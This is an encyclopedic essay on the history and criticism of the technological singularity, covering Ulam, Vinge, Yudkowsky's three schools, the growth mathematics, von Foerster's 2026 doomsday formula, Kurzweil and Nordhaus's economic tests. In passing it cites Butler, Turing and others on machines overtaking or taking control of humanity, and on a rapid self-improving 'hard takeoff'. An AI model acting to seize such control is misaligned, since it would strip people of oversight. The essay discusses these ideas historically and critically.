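# The technological singularity: the history of the idea and its critics

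## What "singularity" means and how the word entered the debate

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition after which human affairs could not continue as before. Most writers who use the term expect machines more intelligent than people to cause it, usually a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Many expect the change to be fast, because such a machine could help design its own successors. Some add that people will merge with the machines or stop dying. The idea has had followers among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and philosophers since the middle of the twentieth century. Its critics have called it bad forecasting, or religion in technical language. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

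The term has no single accepted definition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the idea widely known, defines it as a period in which technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction first defines it as a point at which innovation radically transforms society, then narrows this to the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. A century of very fast technological change without superhuman minds would fit Kurzweil's wording but not the narrower definition.

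### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it has no finite value there. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. The function grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined.

Suppose someone fits a curve of this kind to world population or economic output, with the calendar date in place of x. At some date, the formula will give no answer. Hardly anyone concludes that output will then be infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible, and complained that the word leads people to assume a literal infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Such a formula may still describe the approach to that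 date quite well until factors it leaves out take over.

The image from physics is the black hole. According to the equations of gravity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at its centre, which physicists generally take as a sign that the equations no longer apply. The event horizon surrounds the centre. No light escapes from inside this boundary, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Writers on the singularity have borrowed the breakdown of the rules from the centre and the inability to look ahead from the horizon.

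Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, says that the technological term comes from black holes, not mathematics. But Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to establish the term, used both analogies. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and a physical one as a place where the rules profoundly change. Eden's derivation is also hard to reconcile with the earliest known use of the word in this connection, which dates from before anyone spoke of black holes.

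### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in a long obituary of John von Neumann, his friend of twenty-five years, written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, who died in February 1957, had worked on quantum theory, game theory and the first electronic computers. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

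This one sentence is all there is, and it is in Ulam's words. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann directly on the chance that humanity will lose interest in science, but he puts no quotation marks around the singularity sentence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the speakers chose the word "singularity". The sentence is already in the draft that he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, which he described as "written in haste". The draft is included in the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), in *Ulam Obituary*, a file at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam went on to revise the text around the sentence, but the sentence itself was printed unchanged.

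The word "essential" may be meant in its mathematical sense. In complex analysis, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small. It therefore follows no trend there, not even towards infinity as 1/x does near zero. On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis, which means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Singularities can block this extension. If Ulam meant the two phrases together, the singularity would be the point where extrapolation from history fails. But he does not connect them, and "essential" may just mean "fundamental".

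The sentence is about technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had worked on computers and on a theory of automata, both of which Ulam describes a few pages later. This omission matters more for the later history than what the sentence says. Ulam also reports that von Neumann's forecasts were mixed. His guesses about the Second World War were mostly very good, but he thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, and it did not come.

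Later writers have given this sentence a lot of weight. Eden treats it as von Neumann's own forecast and calls it the "canonical definition". According to Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, transhumanists, who want to overcome the limits of human biology with technology, collectively name von Neumann as the originator of the concept. A second-hand recollection of one conversation is weak evidence for that claim.

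### Vinge's change of subject

The present meaning comes from Vinge. He recalled in 2001 that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his one-page article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared the result to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Sandberg mistakenly credits the coinage to Vinge's better-known 1993 essay, which appeared ten years after the *Omni* article.

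Vinge knew that he meant something different from von Neumann. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quotes Ulam's sentence and remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. In his 2001 account, he mentions the obituary when describing his search for precursors for the 1993 essay. This suggests, but does not prove, that Vinge arrived at the word independently and linked it to von Neumann only later.

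His narrower meaning did not last long. In an April 1989 *Analog* story by Marc Stiegler, which the dictionary also cites, a character explains that singularity will come when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", but the passage does not mention minds greater than ours.

### Three schools that partly contradict each other

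By 2007 the confusion was bad enough that one of the idea's leading advocates tried to sort it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, and gave each of them a modest core claim and a strong claim:

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which let a forecaster date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil is the main advocate.
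- **Event horizon.** The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's school.
- **Intelligence explosion.** The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process races up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky put himself here, with the British statistician I. J. Good, who described such a runaway in 1965.

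Any one of the three could be true without the others. Technology might speed up for another century with unenhanced humans doing all the inventing. Machines might also overtake people without any acceleration, as in a simple model that Sandberg builds from a sketch by Yudkowsky. In the model, human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence starts very low and grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt. The lines cross at t = (X − a)/b. Because people are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, the machines will seem to make no progress for a long time and then leap past, even though they improve at the constant rate b.

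Yudkowsky also argues that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can describe 2099. If the strong explosion claim is right, the curve is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the strong horizon claim, because it predicts a rapid rise to the physical limits, which would happen past the horizon. So a person who holds all three strong claims is contradicting themselves, and evidence for one of them, such as faster chips, can count against another.

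Yudkowsky took part in the dispute, and his list is incomplete. Sandberg, who traces the same three groupings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, counts nine meanings in the literature. In one, which is nearly the reverse of the popular idea, the singularity is an inflexion point where accelerating growth begins to slow. Yudkowsky had dismissed that usage as a definition without an argument. He was equally impatient with what he called "apocalyptism", the view among outsiders that the singularity is a religion for geeks. Scholars of religion have since taken that view more seriously than he did.

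### Is it one hypothesis?

The computer scientist Amnon Eden and his colleagues began studying the arguments for and against the singularity in 2009, but could not judge the criticisms because it was unclear what the critics were attacking. According to Eden's later summary, accounts differed on what would cause the singularity, what would follow from it, how long it would take, and whether the resulting mind would be a machine or an enhanced human. They also differed on whether it was an event or a period, and whether there had been others before it. The researchers invited proponents and opponents to answer each other in a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. In its opening chapter, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) settled for "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century.

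The disagreement about timescale is large. Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", which would last years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one.

The kind of mind matters at least as much. An extract from the 2012 chapter on the Eden Study website describes two "very different scenarios". In one, software improves itself until it surpasses everyone. In the other, people amplify their own intelligence and become posthumans who have overcome ageing and disease. Eden observes that writers usually present the first as a threat to human existence and the second as humanity's greatest triumph, so the same word can stand for the worst outcome or the best. But Vinge passed on a friend's argument that enhanced humans might be more dangerous than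 machines, because they would keep violent tendencies that evolved over millions of years, which machines designed from scratch need not have.

Despite all this, Eden concluded that the term is coherent, and that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The formula is useful but has exceptions. Ulam's sentence, which is Eden's own canonical definition, doesn't include superintelligence, and Sandberg's straight-line model doesn't include acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, writing in the 2012 volume, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but denied the discontinuity. He argued that, on a cosmic scale, the step to superintelligence need not matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. It seems more accurate to say that the three ingredients often occur together, and that much of the argument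 is over whether they must.

### Chronology, 1863 to 2026

| Year | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, novelist | Publishes "Darwin among the Machines", an early treatment of machines overtaking people |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, mathematician | Expects machines to take control at some stage, and cites Butler |
| 1958 | Stanislaw Ulam, mathematician | Reports the conversation about an "essential singularity" |
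| 1965 | I. J. Good, statistician | Argues that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines |
| 1983 | Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | Ties the word to minds greater than human |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Predicts that machines will succeed humanity and that people could move their minds into computers |
| 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Writes principles for "Singularitarians", who work to bring the singularity about |
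| 2000 | Bill Joy, computer scientist | Warns that new technologies could make humans an endangered species |
| 2002 | Theodore Modis, physicist and sceptic | Holds that growth follows an S-shaped curve and will slow down |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Sets the date at 2045 |
| 2010 | David Chalmers, philosopher | Brings the argument into academic philosophy |
| 2011 | Paul Allen, Microsoft co-founder and sceptic | Publishes "The Singularity Isn't Near" |
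| 2012 | Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, sceptics | Call belief in the singularity a matter of faith |
| 2024 | David Thorstad, philosopher and sceptic | Argues that the case for the hypothesis is surprisingly thin |
| 2026 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jack Clark, AI company leaders | Say that the singularity has begun |

### The separable claims

Thorstad attacked the hypothesis by dividing it into separate claims. According to the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he distinguishes three: that machines will become able to raise their own intelligence, that this self-improvement will continue at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that it will cause a sharp break in human history. The wider literature needs a slightly different division, because many writers promise or fear things that have little to do with growth rates.

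Discussions of the singularity involve five distinct claims. The first is that progress is accelerating towards a limit, which is a question about historical data and how people select it. The second is that machines will design better machines in a runaway process, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The third is that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. This is a claim about the limits of knowledge, and it could be false even if the runaway process happens. The fourth is a promise that people will leave the body and escape death, which depends on what a person is as well as on engineering. The fifth is that humanity now stands on a threshold between one condition and another, which is as much an interpretation of the present as a forecast.

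## The claim that history is accelerating towards a limit

To predict a date from historical data, a forecaster fits a formula to past values of some quantity, then extends the formula forward. Whether this produces a date depends on the kind of formula, and two equations that look nearly the same can behave very differently.

### Why one curve reaches infinity and the other never does

Suppose a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, so that dx/dt = kx, where k is a positive constant. Dividing by x and integrating gives exponential growth, x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is about 0.69/k however large x becomes, and x is finite at every date.

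Now suppose that x grows at a rate proportional to its square, so that dx/dt = kx². Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), so x goes to infinity as t approaches that time. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up, and they call this kind of growth hyperbolic. The quantity doubles halfway to the blow-up, doubles again after half of the remaining time, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

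With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 per year, both curves start out growing at 2% a year. After ten years they stand at 1.22 and 1.25, a gap that patchy historical data could easily hide. The exponential reaches 7.4 after a century, while the hyperbola reaches 50 after 49 years and goes to infinity at year 50. Any power above 1, not just 2, eventually produces this kind of blow-up.

A forecaster can derive a date from the growth of a quantity x in two ways. If the curve is a hyperbola, plotting 1/x against time gives a straight line that slopes down, and the date is where the line reaches zero. The data determine the date, if the formula is right. If the curve is an exponential, plotting the logarithm of x gives a straight line that rises forever, so the forecaster has to choose a level that matters and find when the line crosses it.

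The economist William Nordhaus gives an example of the second method in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He puts the human brain at around 10¹⁸ computations per second and the fastest supercomputer of 2016 at 93 × 10¹⁵, with supercomputer speeds growing by 82% a year. At that rate, supercomputers would match the brain's speed in 2020, although Nordhaus writes 2017. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard ranking did so in 2022. The predicted date was roughly right, but it applies only to hardware, and Nordhaus warns that speed does not translate easily into intelligence.

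Exponential growth can also be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

### Henry Adams and the square roots of history

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a date for the end of history's acceleration almost half a century before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" is dated 1 January 1909 and was published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The title refers to Willard Gibbs's rule in chemistry about the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Adams proposed treating human thought as such a substance, which changes phase suddenly at a critical point. He replaced pressure with "attraction" and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume.

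He needed one phase with known dates. He chose what he called the Mechanical Phase, which began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and which he took to end in 1900. He also needed a law of acceleration. By his reckoning, the force at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. He tried the path of a comet falling towards the sun and rejected it because comets accelerate too slowly. He settled on a "law of squares" borrowed from electricity, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. Turned round to give durations, each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

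| Phase | Length in years | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 (300²) | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 (√300) | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 (√17.5) | 1921 |

In 1921, on this scheme, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would move to about 2025. (The square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5.)

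Better data could not fix the arithmetic, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and nothing in history makes the year the right one. Measured in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600, so the Electric Phase should last 60 months and the final phase should be over before the end of 1905. Measured in centuries, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3, so the next two phases should last 1.73 and 1.32, and the final one should end around 2205.

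Nor do the dates in the sequence approach a limit. Repeated square roots of 300 shrink towards 1, not zero, so the phases after 1921 would go on for ever, each soon lasting little more than a year. Adams stopped at 1921 because he thought nothing lay beyond the ether, the invisible medium that physicists had supposed to carry light, except pure mathematics and metaphysics. Physicists were already giving up the ether when he wrote.

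Adams said that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the proper job to physicists, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failed forecast. He was also undecided about whether the limit would bring a long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had expected, or control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

### The population formula that ended on a Friday

The clearest example of a hyperbola fitted to history is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

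Biologists usually assume that growth per head falls as a population becomes more crowded, so the number of fruit flies in a milk bottle levels off along an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures who can communicate can instead form coalitions, until the whole population plays against nature as a single player, and that more members make the coalition more effective. They therefore modelled growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), which rises with the population N. This gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), under which the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

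They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and got k = 0.990, give or take 0.009. The power of N is therefore 2.01, so humanity had apparently been following dx/dt = kx² almost exactly for two thousand years. The solution is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t the calendar year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. The authors noted that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

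The 0.87 in the date corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth. The paper's margin of error was 5.5 years, so the exact day was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe that people would multiply to infinity, and that he used the equation to get attention. The paper's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children.

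Here is what the formula gives for the middle of several years, next to rounded modern estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For decades the world's population stayed above the tongue-in-cheek doomsday forecast. Umpleby, who kept a record of the debate, wrote to *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, although current estimates put it no higher than the forecast by then. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

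Population growth did not keep up with the formula, which requires an annual rate of roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960, nearly 4% in 2000 and over 70% in 2025. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%, because people have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, describes a loop in which more people produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed a larger population. The loop broke in the 1960s, when gains in technology stopped turning into gains in population.

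*End of the world in 2026?*, a physicist's post with an interactive version of the model, attributes the model's error to a different omission, finite resources. A companion post, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a term for crowding and gets a curve that fits the population data reasonably well. But the fit doesn't show that limited resources slowed population growth. Birth rates fell furthest in rich countries with plenty of food, which is hard to explain by scarcity.

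The first of these posts also reports that a doomsday around 2100, with k = 1.17, fits reasonably well. The margin of 5.5 years in the original paper covers only the error in the fit, not the possibility that the formula is wrong. Run backwards, the equation puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and von Foerster and his colleagues warned readers to expect inconsistencies if they went that far back. Readers needed the same warning about the equation's results for the last few decades before 2026.

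### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's claim is broader than one about population, but mathematically weaker. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that feedback accelerates evolutionary processes. Such a process uses the methods produced at one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as evolutionary processes, and sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

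The feedback gives dx/dt = kx, and the extra resources make k grow as k₀e^(ct). The solution is a double exponential, x = x₀ exp[(k₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]. Its doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and x is finite on every date. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth looks infinite only to people with unenhanced brains.

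Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines, starting with those used in the 1890 US census. On a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In his account, Moore's law is the fifth "paradigm" to deliver this growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another paradigm to take over.

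In the stacked S-curve model, each technology follows a logistic curve, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M), where M is its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is practically exponential. At half the ceiling, growth per unit has halved, and from then on the curve flattens. Kurzweil agrees that every paradigm flattens, but he holds that overall growth does not, because a new paradigm starts as the old one slows. For overall growth to remain steadily exponential, each successor has to arrive in time and have a ceiling higher by the right factor. Four successions in computing make it reasonable to expect a fifth, but they don't establish a law, and the feedback argument doesn't explain why a suitable successor must always exist.

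The extension of the claim from computing to progress in general rests on much less rigorous measurements. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end reproduces this figure, giving 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. A much bigger problem than this difference is that nobody has defined a "year of progress" in a way that does not depend on the judgement of the person counting.

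#### The milestone chart

Kurzweil drew a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* to show the same acceleration over the whole history of life, and readers have argued about it ever since. Each point is a major event, such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both scales go up in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

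Much of that line comes from the way the chart is built. An event 1,000 years ago cannot have been followed by a gap of 5,000 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal, and the logarithmic scales compress the scatter below it. If someone lists three evenly spaced events for every power of ten in age, such as three between a billion and 100 million years ago and three between 1,000 and 100 years ago, the line will be perfect. People remember recent events in more detail, so most lists will look something like this, and a scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line ending in 1500. Von Foerster also used a chart with two logarithmic scales, but he estimated the end date from the data, while the milestone chart sets it at the present in advance.

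Kurzweil was accused of choosing events to suit his argument. In response, he plotted fifteen lists of events by other people and institutions, among them Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists show the same trend, which answers that charge but does not address a bias towards the recent past that all of them probably share.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists, and he drew the opposite conclusion from them. In work published in 2002 and in a later chapter for the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Modis reduced them to 28 milestones, which he assumed were equally important. He then measured the complexity each milestone added by how soon the next one followed. Both an exponential and a logistic curve fit the resulting series, but Modis preferred the logistic because he knew of no natural growth process without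 a ceiling. On his fit, the rate of change peaked around the time he was writing, and later milestones should come further and further apart.

Modis's measure has the same problem as the lists, because complexity rises automatically wherever the compilers crowded their events together. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from its lower half alone. His forecast still differs sharply from Kurzweil's. If the exponential is right, events as important as the splitting of the atom should by now be arriving every few years or faster, whereas Modis's logistic puts them decades apart. The advances in AI in the 2020s do not look like a slowdown, but they can fit the logistic if they are all counted as one milestone, which suggests that counting milestones cannot settle which curve is right.

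#### Infinity, knees and horizons

Kurzweil describes progress as exponential, and an exponential function never becomes infinite at a finite time. Popular accounts nevertheless often attribute to him a mathematical singularity that he doesn't claim. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, says that the name refers to a function shooting off towards infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress.

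An exponential curve also has no "knee", the point after which, according to Kurzweil's *Reinventing humanity*, growth "turns explosive". Since e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt), moving along the curve is the same as changing the vertical scale. The position of the apparent knee therefore depends on the scale of the graph, and from any point on the curve the past looks flat and the future steep. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near".

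Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are merely large enough to make it hard to see past, and not a point of infinity. This reply is consistent with his mathematics, but it gives up the idea that the growth curve itself contains a limit. It leaves only a claim about how far ahead people can see, which no growth curve can establish.

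### Saturation and the complexity brake

Critics often complain that Kurzweil chose technologies that happened to be growing fast. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint, and a respondent there objects that it is of little use without examples.

In "Moore's Curse", a 2015 column for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vaclav Smil, a scientist who has spent decades measuring energy and materials, argued that the microchip has given people a false idea of how fast technology in general improves. American corn yields had risen by about 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbines by about 1.5% a year over the twentieth century. The speed of travel between continents rose from about 35 km/h by ocean liner in 1900 to 885 km/h by Boeing 707 in 1958, or 5.6% a year. Airliners today fly at nearly the same speed as the 707, so a forecaster in 1958 who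 extended the trend of the previous half century would have been badly wrong.

Kurzweil's book has a chapter of replies to critics, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints part of it. He places this kind of objection under "It will flatten", the criticism from Malthus. He answers that particular technologies do flatten, but that the physical limits on computing are very far away. Nordhaus, who is sceptical of the conclusion, gives a figure that supports him on this point. The ENIAC of the 1940s needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, and a desktop computer now needs roughly ten trillion times less. Kurzweil has also come to limit the law to information technologies. Smil's examples don't refute that version, but it is a law about history only if food, transport and housing become information technologies as well.

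Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster hardware is not enough. Somebody must also write the software, and they thought scientists would first need a deep understanding of human cognition. They argued that this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the further researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They expected the singularity to take a very long time, if it came at all.

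Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking and had cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole is predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual research projects and technology as a whole. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

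AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the original argument into steps and finds too little evidence in it to judge them. It lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Later developments count against the assumption that the first was necessary. Developers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, without a scientific theory of cognition. The complexity brake may still be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

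The AI researcher Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and they build on everything found before. This objection is related to the previous one but does not depend on the brain. He says the usual evidence for exponential progress, such as the number of patents, measures how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. If he is right, Kurzweil's feedback exists, but the rising difficulty of research cancels it out. The weak point is again the unit, because calling progress linear requires deciding how much one discovery counts compared with another.

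### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can use prices to measure different goods in a common unit, which makes Nordhaus's study the most useful test of the claim so far. He observes that fast computers do not necessarily produce a fast-growing economy. By his estimate, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, while the American economy grew by less than 5% a year on average. Electronic output cannot replace food, and production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information.

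Whether growth speeds up then depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly producers shift from one input to another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, cheap computing takes a shrinking share of costs, and whatever improves slowest eventually limits growth. If it is above 1, information capital (computers, software and the like) takes a growing share. Growth then speeds up, because the economy uses this capital to produce more of it.

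Nordhaus ran a simple simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital improving at 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although labour's share of income fell towards zero. As capital comes to dominate the model, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Output therefore follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and does not become infinite in finite time. Nordhaus therefore had to choose a threshold for the singularity, which he set at economic growth above 20% a year.

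Economists have also written equations like von Foerster's. If new knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to a power above 1, growth goes to infinity. Nordhaus says that economists have not taken this possibility seriously, because productivity has not accelerated and because the equation ignores diminishing returns to research.

He looked first at what consumers buy. In American data going back to 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows overall growth by perhaps 0.1% a year. Then he applied six tests to production:

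| If a singularity were coming | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour would substitute easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would be rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income would be rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
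| Capital would grow ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital would be a rising share of all capital | Rising, but from a low base | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Hidden gains from computing would show up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

With his sixth test, Nordhaus answered Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who had said that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agreed that they miss some of it. But if unmeasured computing power were transforming the rest of the economy, productivity in other industries should have been growing unusually fast, and it was not. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

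Nordhaus's tests are strong evidence about the past but weaker as a forecast. For more than half a century, the fastest sustained improvement in the history of technology did not make the American economy accelerate, and anyone who infers from falling chip prices that civilisation as a whole is accelerating has to explain why it did not. The estimates of a century or more assume that existing trends will continue at their existing speed, whereas the hypothesis is that the speed will change. Nordhaus's data also end around 2015, before AI could do much of the work that people are paid for. He intended the tests to be updated as new figures came in.

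Other economists have asked what would happen if machines could do that work. In a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, output grows at a familiar 4.3% a year until machine intelligence becomes widespread, and then at roughly the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40%. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could bring back the loop behind von Foerster's curve. Growth in the distant past was faster than exponential because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. More output stopped leading to more people when families became smaller. If AI can replace workers, including researchers, an economy can again turn output into more workers by building them, which Davidson thought might push world growth above 30% a year.

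Nordhaus would not call that impossible. His model has the same result whenever information substitutes easily enough for people, and he thought that a singularity would require AI to do everything people do, including reading bedtime stories. Historical growth curves cannot show whether machines can do that.

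## Machines that design better machines

The argument that machines will improve themselves is that people build machines by thinking, so a machine that thought better than people would also build better machines. It rests on this claim about ability and does not depend on a historical curve. The first clear statement of this inference came almost a century after Samuel Butler warned that machines would overtake people.

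### Butler and Turing

Butler, later a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* signed "Cellarius". According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he had got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper.

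Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. Butler argues that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, so watches may one day replace clocks entirely. He predicts that machines will succeed humanity as master of the earth, because people are giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to them what intellect is to us. He calls for every machine to be destroyed at once, and says that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

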